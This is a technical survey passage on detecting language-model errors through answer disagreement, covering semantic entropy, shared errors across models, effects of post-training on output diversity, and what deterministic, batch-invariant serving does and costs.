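Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how much models' errors overlap, because a plausible wrong option can lead every model to the same mistake. But models also make similar errors without fixed options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

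How much a correlation matters depends on how often the models are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether statements were true. If the two models wrongly accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the share of false statements that both accept is

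$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false statement in 6.3% of cases. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 13.0%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 11.1%. Lowering both error rates to 20% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 gives 9.8%, a larger reduction than lowering the correlation to 0.26.

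The two correlations in this example are averages for pairs of models within and across families, which Gorbett and colleagues measured with one kind of probe on 15 open models. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, this share was slightly higher across families. A checker from another company is therefore not necessarily better, and its accuracy may matter more than who made it.

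Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that some shared errors exist. They asked each model to judge a statement and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the truth.

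### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, one false claim can make samples of the next claim agree more. If a biography wrongly calls someone a doctor, the model may then name a medical school. Samples drawn from that point may agree on the school because they all start from the same mistake.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) calls this snowballing and measures it in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio rose to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, which made fewer errors after true claims, but whose errors were more likely to come in runs.

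Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy could detect these runs. The test compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it.

| Qwen3 model | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, following false claims | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
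| 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the following claims, which were almost four times as numerous. The score fell by about a third, not to zero, so Chakrabarti overstates the result in describing the detector as blind to them. The comparison also covers only false claims, so the table does not show how well semantic entropy separates the following claims from true ones, which might still have lower entropy.

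Chakrabarti also compared each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Both the model's own uncertainty and its distance from the stronger model jumped when a false claim began. The uncertainty fell by half within one token, while the distance took three to five. The comparison with the stronger model therefore still indicated a problem briefly after the first model's own uncertainty had largely disappeared.

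### Questions with more than one right answer

Samples can also disagree when all of them are correct. A model asked ten times to name an animal that lives in the desert might give ten different correct answers. Their discrete semantic entropy would be 2.30, the same as for ten different guesses at the year a museum opened.

Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and better training or a web search could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which does not specify the championship, so even a model that knew every result could not settle on one answer. Uncertainty over questions with several valid answers does not fit either category well. The desert question is clear, and a model that knows many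 desert animals already knows enough to answer it.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests these cases separately. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third leaves out so much context that the model should ask what the user means. The researchers tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

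The scores below show how much accuracy improves when a system rejects the answers that a measure ranks as most suspect. Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. For ambiguous questions, the researchers counted any definite answer as an error and only a request for clarification as correct.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
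|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 measures did worse on average when questions had several right answers, though a few improved slightly on two of the five models. The models were about as accurate on these questions as on those with one right answer, but their correct answers varied and each had a lower probability, which made them look more like errors. If a model spreads its probability evenly over $N$ different valid answers, its semantic entropy is $\ln N$ even though every answer it gives is correct.

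On the ambiguous questions, by contrast, the models usually settled on one reading and answered consistently, rather than giving different answers for different readings. They almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Disagreement is therefore a poor test of whether a question is clear.

A standard formula divides the entropy of the answers into a part due to the question and a part due to the model. If $A$ is the answer and $R$ is the reading of question $x$, then

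$$H(A \mid x) = I(A; R \mid x) + H(A \mid R, x)$$

The first term on the right measures how much the answer depends on the reading, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. Suppose "the championship" could equally well mean the men's or the women's. If a model answers for each championship equally often and always names the correct winner, the total entropy is 0.69, all of it in the first term because the question is ambiguous. If it picks at random between the same two teams under either reading, the total is also 0.69, but all of it is in the second term because the model lacks the knowledge to answer. If it always names the winner of the men's championship, both terms are zero, even though the question is still ambiguous.

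Several methods estimate the first term by clarifying a question in different ways and checking whether the answers change. *From Answers to Interpretations* argues that answers can hide or exaggerate the ambiguity, and proposes examining the plausible readings directly. This can also save computation, because a system that will ask for clarification does not need to generate answers first. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a separate signal for ambiguity makes uncertainty better at predicting errors, but its trained models need examples that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

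Semantic entropy also treats compatible answers, such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", as different. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) argues that this counts a difference in precision as uncertainty, and uses the logical relations between answers instead.

### How post-training narrows the spread

Post-training, which follows a model's initial training to predict text, can make its sampled answers more alike. In one common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a group of answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. Other tokens become less likely because probabilities must add up to 1. The favored answer then appears more often in the next group and becomes even more likely.

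Suppose the right answer to a question has a probability of 0.6, the only other answer has 0.4, and each round of training doubles the odds of the right answer. Its probability rises to 0.75, 0.86 and 0.92 over three rounds, and the chance that two samples disagree falls from 48% to 14%. Concentrating probability on one answer does no harm when that answer is right, but the same tendency may spread to questions where the favored answer is wrong.

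In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on mathematics problems. The entropy of its token probabilities fell sharply, and its answers became less diverse. Entropy also fell on prompts from other subjects, though by less. After training, the model gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two probabilities narrowed.

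The model's mathematics could improve without this loss. Jin and colleagues also trained a version with an extra reward for entropy, which took effect whenever the entropy dropped below its original level. This version's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition kept rising and eventually passed that of the model trained without the extra reward.

Sampled text can vary less in wording without varying less in meaning. To separate the two, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, built trees of possible solutions to 235 AIME problems and grouped steps that meant the same. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained to imitate stronger models' written solutions. The reinforcement-trained models had stronger preferences among both wordings and meanings, and their sampled steps covered fewer meanings. They also recovered better from distracting steps and, in separate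 maze tests, followed the rules more reliably. Some of the variety they lost may therefore have been faulty reasoning.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often ten sampled answers all fell into one group on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. This happened on 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the version with post-training. In a series of models based on Mistral-7B, the share was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers, and 4.0% after direct preference optimization. It was only 0.5% for Tulu 3, a Llama-based model whose post-training combined preference optimization with verifiable rewards. How much post-training increases agreement therefore depends heavily on the training recipe.

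Whether sampled answers count as agreeing depends on how they are grouped. In Liu's main test of 790 questions, all ten samples fell into a single group on 40% of questions when the grouping used shared word pairs, and on 79% when it used embeddings. With shared word pairs, the figure was still 38% at a temperature of 1.5. On the questions with a single group, measures of disagreement have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. The entropy of the token probabilities reached 0.60, so it was only slightly informative.

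When sampled answers vary less, vote shares become overconfident unless accuracy also rises. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in a Mistral model that became much less well calibrated after preference optimization. Reinforcement learning does not always have the same effect. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained three models on 10,000 questions with a reward for correct answers only. Calibration hardly changed, and neither did semantic entropy's average AUROC over four question sets, which went from 0.75 to 0.77 for Llama, from 0.79 to 0.78 for Qwen and from 0.74 to 0.75 for Mistral.

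### Training variation back in

If training can remove the variation that exposes errors, it may also restore it. Li and colleagues tried two ways. The first trains a model on several differently worded versions of the right answer to each question. The second uses preference optimization to favor a list of varied wordings over a list of near-repetitions. Both methods teach the model to vary only its wording, but Li and colleagues found that the meaning of its answers also varied more, mainly when it was hallucinating.

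The experiments covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each tested on three question sets. The average AUROC of semantic entropy over the nine combinations was 0.71 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with both methods together. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one answer per question, raised it to 0.74, so about half of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself rather than the added diversity.

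Yu and colleagues target repeated errors more directly. A reward for correctness gives every wrong answer the same zero, whether the wrong answers agree or not, so the model has no reason to avoid repeating one of them. They add a second reward. If $Q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the other answers that agree with it, the additional reward is

$$r = Q\hat{p} + (1-Q)(1-\hat{p})$$

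Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four answers are right, three give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. Each right answer agrees with three of the other seven and gets a reward of 0.43. Each of the three matching wrong answers differs from five of the other seven and gets 0.71, while the remaining wrong answer differs from all seven and gets 1. The right answers also get 1 for being correct. If the two rewards have equal weight, each right answer gets a total of 1.43, the single wrong answer gets 1, and each repeated wrong answer gets the lowest total, 0.71.

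The second reward would not work on its own, because a model that gets almost everything wrong can earn nearly the maximum by giving a different wrong answer every time. Yu and colleagues therefore give correctness more weight at first and raise the weight of the second reward as training goes on.

They trained the models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and three others. To measure calibration, they turned semantic entropy into a confidence score, $e^{-\mathrm{SE}}$, so an entropy of 1.28 gives a confidence of 0.28. The calibration error below is the average gap between this score and actual accuracy.

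| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Mistral | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

AUROC also improved on all three question sets that the models had not trained on, which suggests that they had learned something more general than which HotpotQA answers to vary. Compared with training for correctness alone, average accuracy was about two percentage points lower for Llama, one point lower for Qwen and unchanged for Mistral. The method also needs an answer key during training, and if the key contains a common misconception, training rewards the model for repeating it.

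## What "deterministic" can mean when a model is served

A service can return the same text every time someone repeats a question, even if the model's sampled answers would vary. Engineers call at least four ways of doing this "deterministic". Some do not quite produce identical text, and some still let a user draw different samples.

### Four arrangements

Greedy decoding removes chance from the choice of words. But on most servers, the probabilities shift slightly with the number of other requests in progress, so the same question can still get different answers.

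Sampling with a fixed seed makes the random draw repeatable. Changing the seed gives a new sample. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers but gives the same result when rerun with the same seed in the same numerical environment.

Servers usually process several users' requests together, in a batch, because this is much faster. Computation is batch-invariant if a request's numerical results do not depend on the other requests in its batch. Batch invariance is a property of the arithmetic, not of the method for choosing words, so an operator can combine it with either greedy decoding or sampling.

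A service can also store its first reply to a question and send that copy to everyone who asks the same question later. The stored reply may itself be a random sample. In the museum example, where the years have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the service has a one in ten chance of storing the least likely year and repeating it from then on. Many servers also reuse intermediate results for text that the model has already processed, such as the start of a long conversation, but in that case the model still generates a new answer.

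| Arrangement | Asking the same question again | Getting a different sample |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, ordinary server | Usually the same answer, but the text can change with server load | Not possible |
| Sampling with a fixed seed, ordinary server | Often the same text, but load can change it | Change the seed |
| Greedy decoding, batch-invariant | Identical text | Not possible |
| Sampling with a fixed seed, batch-invariant | Identical text | Change the seed |
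| Stored answer | Identical text | Only by bypassing the store |

Batch-invariant sampling therefore makes every answer reproducible while still drawing from the whole distribution. Asking the museum question with ten different seeds gives ten answers that disagree as much as ten ordinary samples would. Repeating the question with the same seeds on the same system gives the same ten answers, and so the same vote share and semantic entropy. This only works if the interface accepts a seed, and some providers have withdrawn such settings.

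### How a seed selects a sample

SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has a sampler built for this purpose, which Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, describe. It computes a pseudo-random number for each token from the seed, converts that number into a quantity called Gumbel noise, and adds the noise to the token's score. The token with the highest total wins. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $u_i$ is its pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, then at temperature 1 the sampler picks

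$$\arg\max_i \left[ z_i - \ln(-\ln u_i) \right]$$

If the numbers were truly random, each token would be chosen with exactly its softmax probability. The table shows the rule applied to the museum question, using the logarithms of the four probabilities as scores and two invented sets of random numbers.

| | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without noise | −0.92 | −1.20 | −1.61 | −2.30 | A |
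| Total with one seed | −0.55 | 1.05 | −1.80 | −1.63 | B |
| Total with another seed | 0.58 | −1.12 | −1.24 | −1.27 | A |

The first seed always gives B and the second always gives A as long as the scores stay the same, but on an ordinary server the scores may change. Suppose a simpler sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers A if it is below 0.400. If the server gets busier and the scores change enough to move that boundary to 0.402, a draw of 0.401 gives A instead of B. Hydari and Iqbal therefore say that a seed usually cannot remove this kind of variation in a service that someone else runs.

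Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, write the stronger guarantee as a contract. If $Y$ is the text, $x$ the prompt, $s$ the seed, and $\mathcal{B}$ and $\mathcal{B}'$ any two situations on the server, then

$$Y(x, s; \mathcal{B}) = Y(x, s; \mathcal{B}')$$

Here, "situation" covers the other requests, their order of arrival and the request's place in the batch. The contract applies only to outputs that share a seed. To meet it, their system attaches the random-number generator to the request instead of to its slot in the batch, so a request still uses its own random numbers if it moves to another slot. The contract holds only while the model, sampling settings, hardware and software stay the same.

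Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a formal definition with the same structure. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state must produce scores that are identical, bit for bit, at every position. They point out that a system can meet this definition and still compute the wrong scores.

Part of the dispute over deterministic serving comes from treating these arrangements as the same. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that determinism hides a model's uncertainty, removes the alternative lines of reasoning that voting relies on, and makes rare dangerous outputs hard to find. Their strictest category, bitwise determinism, excludes sampling by definition. Their objections are reasonable when a service gives only one greedy answer per prompt, but they do not apply to batch-invariant sampling. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues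 (2026) sampled 512 answers to math problems at temperature 1 and reproduced all of them bit for bit in different batches.

Joshi and colleagues would prefer "distributional reproducibility", in which individual answers may differ between runs but their frequencies stay stable. Batch-invariant sampling with varied seeds achieves this and also lets people replay individual answers.

### Why greedy output still varies

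Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives the exact total, 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits among many small processing units. How it splits them depends on how much work there is. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of four numbers, $a$ to $d$. If a request is alone in its batch, the GPU may use two units, one to add $a + b$ and the other to add $c + d$, and then add the two results. If the batch contains four requests, each unit already has enough work, so a single unit adds all four numbers in turn. The rounding may differ between the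 two cases, even though the request is the same.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, attributes the variation in outputs to the other requests a server is handling. The server would produce the same outputs if it received the same set of requests, but users cannot control what other people are asking at that moment, so the results look random to them. The post rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because GPU units finish in an unpredictable order. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times produces the same bits each time, and the operations that generate text do not normally depend on which unit finishes first.

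Server load is not always the cause of varying output. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt through Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA H100 with nothing else in the batch and still got different texts. At step 280 of 320, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of two tokens. The variation disappeared when they switched off cuDNN attention, an NVIDIA software component.

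A tiny numerical difference can change a greedy choice only if the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the scores were when the choice changed. They ran a small model on 32,640 next-token decisions, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed 62 times, and each time the two highest scores had differed by less than 0.05, which makes the leading token at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Only 4.3% of all decisions were that close.

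The number format also matters. That test used float16. In a separate comparison on one GPU, the top token changed 45 times with float16 and 320 times with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits. It never changed with a 32-bit format, but that format takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

A quick check can miss the effect of batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores were the same at every batch size they tried when texts were 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of the decisions.

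### Eighty texts about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers were the same.

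Queens is part of New York City, so both continuations are true, and the variation reflects a near-tie between two wordings rather than an error. The split of 992 to 8 mainly reflects how often conditions on the server changed which token ranked first, not the model's probabilities for the two wordings. Greedy decoding switches tokens only when they are close in probability, so sampling at temperature 1 would probably have produced the two wordings in much more equal numbers.

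Long answers are more likely to change than short ones because they contain more tokens. If every token had a 0.3% chance of changing, a ten-token answer would change about 3% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 95% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real near-ties cluster at particular points. Gond and colleagues compared answers from a busy server with answers the same model produced one at a time. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched immediately after it.

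Most of these changes do not affect the final answer. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 grade-school math problems at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text on 790 problems but the answer on only 33. For Llama 3.1 70B, it changed the text on 484 and the answer on 16.

Some changes do alter the answer. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a model attempting the same geometry problem twice with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. The two solutions matched for 1,523 characters, then diverged mid-sentence and reached different answers. Nobody had trained the model between attempts, but the scoring recorded the result as a lost ability. Qi and colleagues found that changing the rest of the batch altered the function call a model generated for two of 188 queries, which in an agent would mean a different action.

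Variation in substance is much more common on some tasks. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) asked four models to identify the faulty lines in programs, 13 times each at temperature zero. The 13 answers included at least two different sets of lines in 42% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of programs. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used models to predict whether students would screen positive for depression. Setting the temperature to zero did not clearly stop a GPT model from changing its predictions.

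*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) was an early study of the problem, using multiple-choice tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores from runs that were supposed to be identical.

### Does variation at temperature zero predict error?

If a greedy answer changes in substance between runs, the model probably gave two options nearly equal probability at some point. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, likewise describes the variation left at temperature zero as limited to the few items where two options are nearly tied. Answers to such items should be wrong more often than average, but no study appears to have tested this directly.

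The nearest evidence comes from *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, which repeated multiple-choice questions with two older models. The first model was right on 66 of the 88 questions it answered consistently and five of the 13 it answered inconsistently. The second was right on 78 of 96 and one of four. Ordinary sampling may have caused the inconsistency, so this is weak evidence about temperature zero. Most errors were also consistent (22 of the first model's 30 and 18 of the second's 21).

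Even if the relationship exists, it is probably a poor substitute for sampling. In the museum example, the scores of A and B differ by $\ln(0.4/0.3) \approx 0.29$. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's float16 test, no token changed at a gap above 0.05. In bfloat16, 99.9% of the numerical differences were at most 0.375, so a difference large enough to put B ahead is possible but rare. A user who kept asking at temperature zero would see A almost every time, but two samples at temperature 1 would disagree 70% of the time.

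The amount of variation also depends on traffic. On a quiet server, an uncertain answer might never change, so its stability is weak evidence that the model is confident.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured variation in token probabilities rather than in the output text. Across four models and several kinds of GPU, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. They suggest that a single run could show how exposed an answer is to this variation. But anyone who can see the probabilities can use them directly as a sign of uncertainty, whether or not they vary.

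### What reproducibility costs

The first batch-invariant implementation was slow. Thinking Machines Lab timed an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 requests for answers of about 100 tokens. vLLM, another open-source serving program, took 26 seconds with its usual settings and 55 seconds in the new deterministic mode. A better attention routine cut that to 42 seconds, or 1.6 times the usual time.

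vLLM and SGLang then added deterministic modes of their own. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on large jobs. It also slowed down everyone in the batch. With 11 requests running, of which only one needed a reproducible answer, speed fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast computation and checks them afterwards. After every 32 or 64 tokens, for example, it recomputes them in a batch of fixed shape, so the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token, and regenerates everything after it. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Users choose which requests must be reproducible, and the rest skip the check, so the same group of 11 ran at 911 tokens per second.

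Other systems control the shape of the batch. CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, reads each prompt separately and then generates text in batches padded to a fixed size. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant computation. Qi and colleagues fix the space each request occupies, which added less than 1% to the latency of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Their guarantee holds when the other requests change, but only if the batch size stays the same.

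Detent, which Xin and colleagues presented in November 2026, keeps the usual fast routines. Many of these are already batch-invariant, and the nondeterminism arises when the server switches between them according to batch size. Detent finds the few settings that control the switching, nine at most in the main tests, and fixes them in advance. Its latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang.

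Detent's speed depends on tuning for the expected traffic. In the worst case, settings chosen for one kind of work took 4.17 times as long on another. Reproducible sampling at temperature 1 also slowed serving somewhat more than these latency figures indicate, with throughput 8% to 16% below that of an ordinary server.

A serving mode called "deterministic" may not produce the same scores every time. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode by comparing scores for the same prompt in different batches. All 296 comparisons matched for Llama 3.1 8B, but for Gemma 3 4B only 193 matched with one attention routine and 242 with another. SGLang's deterministic mode also had mismatches on Gemma. Different scores don't always change the text, but they break the strict guarantee of identical numbers.

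Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to make the model less sensitive to numerical disturbances. They trained small models to keep a minimum gap between the two highest token scores, set at twice the size of a large disturbance. On math problems, the share of answers whose text changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Unlike the other methods, this one changes the model's distribution. For disturbances of 0.375, their rule gives a gap of 0.75, which turns an even split between two tokens into about 68% and 32%. Sampled answers would probably also disagree less.

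### What determinism is for

Developers want reproducible output for debugging and regression testing. Gond and colleagues note that some faults appear only with particular combinations of requests. A developer who cannot recreate the output has trouble finding the cause. Regression tests check that a change to the software has not broken anything, but if the output can vary without such a change, a test may fail even when nothing is broken.

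Evaluation has a similar problem. The geometry solution in *Phantom Gains* changed from one run to the next without any training, and a researcher comparing two versions of a model could easily have mistaken this for a real difference between them. Batch invariance removes that source of error, but judging a model by one answer per question still leaves uncertainty, so a careful evaluation would still use several seeds.

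Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same deployment and settings can audit an output by running the request again and comparing the results bit for bit. Fu and colleagues describe another use, in which an auditor compares outputs from repeated queries to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model without disclosing it.

Fu and colleagues also mention regulatory compliance as a reason to understand this variation. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that handles the same refund request differently on different runs, which can expose a company to compliance problems. A company that has to explain a past decision needs to be able to reproduce it, and a recorded seed on a batch-invariant server is enough to reproduce the model's output. A company that must treat identical applications identically needs the same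 answer each time, which it can get from a fixed seed, batch-invariant greedy decoding or a stored answer. It can still draw more samples for its own checks. As Hydari and Iqbal warn, a seed does not stop a database or web page from changing, so the company also has to keep a record of the data the agent retrieved.

Reinforcement learning needs varied answers because it compares several samples per question, so greedy decoding would be unsuitable. It also needs reproducibility, because many training methods assume that the answers came from exactly the model being trained. That assumption fails if the server that generates the answers and the program that updates the model round their sums differently, because they then assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

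Thinking Machines Lab found that the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly with a standard statistical correction, and it also went smoothly without a correction when the two programs computed identical numbers. Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse with ordinary serving. The average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, the answers were still random samples, but both programs computed the same probabilities for them, and the reward rose to 0.843.

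## What greedy decoding hides and what can still be recovered

The worry about greedy decoding rests on four premises:

1. Disagreement between sampled answers predicts error.
2. Someone who repeats a question to a model that decodes greedily sees no disagreement.
3. Nothing else available to that person carries the same information.
4. Someone would have used the disagreement to catch errors.

If all four premises hold, a service that switches from sampling to greedy decoding removes a warning sign of hallucination. The evidence that disagreement predicts error is good but uneven, and whether anyone would use that warning depends on interfaces and users' habits. The other two premises, which concern decoding itself, are that repeating a question under greedy decoding reveals nothing and that no other signal replaces disagreement.

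### What repetition no longer reveals

If a model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent samples differ with probability

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

For the museum question, where the possible answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, two sampled answers differ 70% of the time. For a question the model answers reliably, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, they differ 9.5% of the time. The table gives the chance of any disagreement within a set of answers.

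| Answers drawn | Museum question | Well-known question |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples | 70% | 9.5% |
| Five samples | 99% | 23% |
| Ten samples | over 99.9% | 40% |
| Any number of greedy answers | 0% | 0% |

The last row assumes exactly reproducible greedy decoding. On an ordinary server, rounding differences change some greedy answers, but too rarely to replace sampling.

Suppose half of a service's questions resemble the museum question and half resemble the well-known one, and the model's probabilities match the evidence. The greedy answer is then wrong on 60% of the museum-like questions and 5% of the others, or 32.5% overall. If the service also draws two samples per question, 53% of the greedy answers are wrong when the samples differ and 19% are wrong when they agree. Two extra greedy answers would always agree, so the estimated chance of error would stay at 32.5% for every question.

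### Which answer greedy decoding returns

As the museum example showed, greedy decoding does not always produce the model's most probable answer. The most probable sentence does not always express that answer either. Suppose a model has five possible replies to a question about when a bridge opened, and A, B and C stand for three different years.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "It opened in B" | 0.20 |
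| "It opened in A" | 0.15 |
| "It was A" | 0.15 |
| "In C" | 0.30 |
| "The bridge opened in A" | 0.20 |

Greedy decoding starts with "It", the most probable first token at 0.50, then picks "opened" over "was" and B over A, so the greedy answer is B. The most probable single sentence gives C. The three sentences that name A have a total probability of 0.50, so A is the most probable meaning and would win a vote among many samples.

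Joshi and colleagues call a case like this a "hidden majority" when the favored answer is also the right one. In their example, a model gives the right label with probability 0.6, but greedy decoding returns the wrong one. A vote among nine samples is right 73% of the time. They also say voting can approach certainty when the right label has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.3 in a two-way choice, a vote among nine samples is right only 10% of the time.

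### The broadest case against determinism

Joshi and colleagues object to determinism as a default for deploying and evaluating models, though they accept it for debugging and regression tests. Their first experiment used four tests from GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark that includes tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They rewrote each item as a paraphrase, with small wording changes, and in a form meant to confuse, none of which should change the right answer. Seventeen models, including GPT-4o and Claude, answered every version once with greedy decoding and ten times at temperature 0.7, where the most common of the ten answers counted as final.

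They then compared accuracy on the rewritten versions with accuracy on the original:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{paraphrased}} + A_{\text{perturbed}} + A_{\text{adversarial}}}{3\,A_{\text{original}}}$$

A model that does equally well on all versions has a ratio of 1. GPT-4o's ratio ranged across tasks from 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy decoding and from 0.87 to 0.93 with voting. Voting helped most of the other models too, although greedy decoding did slightly better for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on movie reviews.

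This experiment compares one greedy answer with ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7, so it changes both the randomness and the number of answers. Isolating the effect of randomness would require a third condition with a single sample at temperature 0.7. In the museum example, if the probabilities match the evidence, a single sample is right less often than the greedy answer, and a ten-sample vote recovers part of the lost accuracy.

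In a second experiment, models labeled short texts by sentiment or sarcasm. For most models, a vote among 16 samples was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than greedy decoding. Gains this large are puzzling because, if the first token settles the label, greedy decoding returns the most probable label and a vote among many samples converges on the same one. Large gains would require the models to write something before the label or to word the same label in several ways. The paper's plot of accuracy against the number of samples is also marked "Placeholder", so these figures need confirmation.

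The remaining comparisons are even less informative about hallucination. For news summaries, the researchers drew eight candidates and selected one using the same scores they used to measure success. LLaMA-3's success rate rose from 48% to 64%, but most of the improvement was in length and style. Its content score rose only from 0.82 to 0.84, and the researchers say the search does not mainly "fix hallucinations".

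A reasoning problem counted as solved if any of 16 sampled chains reached the right answer. Picking out that chain requires an answer key, and on yes-or-no questions 16 random guesses would almost always include the right answer. The results table's caption also refers to "simulated values", so the table is not good evidence of how much greedy decoding loses.

Their reasoning is sound for rare outputs. If 1% of a model's samples are harmful, 32 samples include at least one harmful output 28% of the time, while the greedy output may be harmless on every run. A safety test that uses only greedy decoding can therefore miss harmful outputs from a service that samples. The test is more informative for a service that always decodes greedily, since users who enter the same prompt would not see those rare outputs either.

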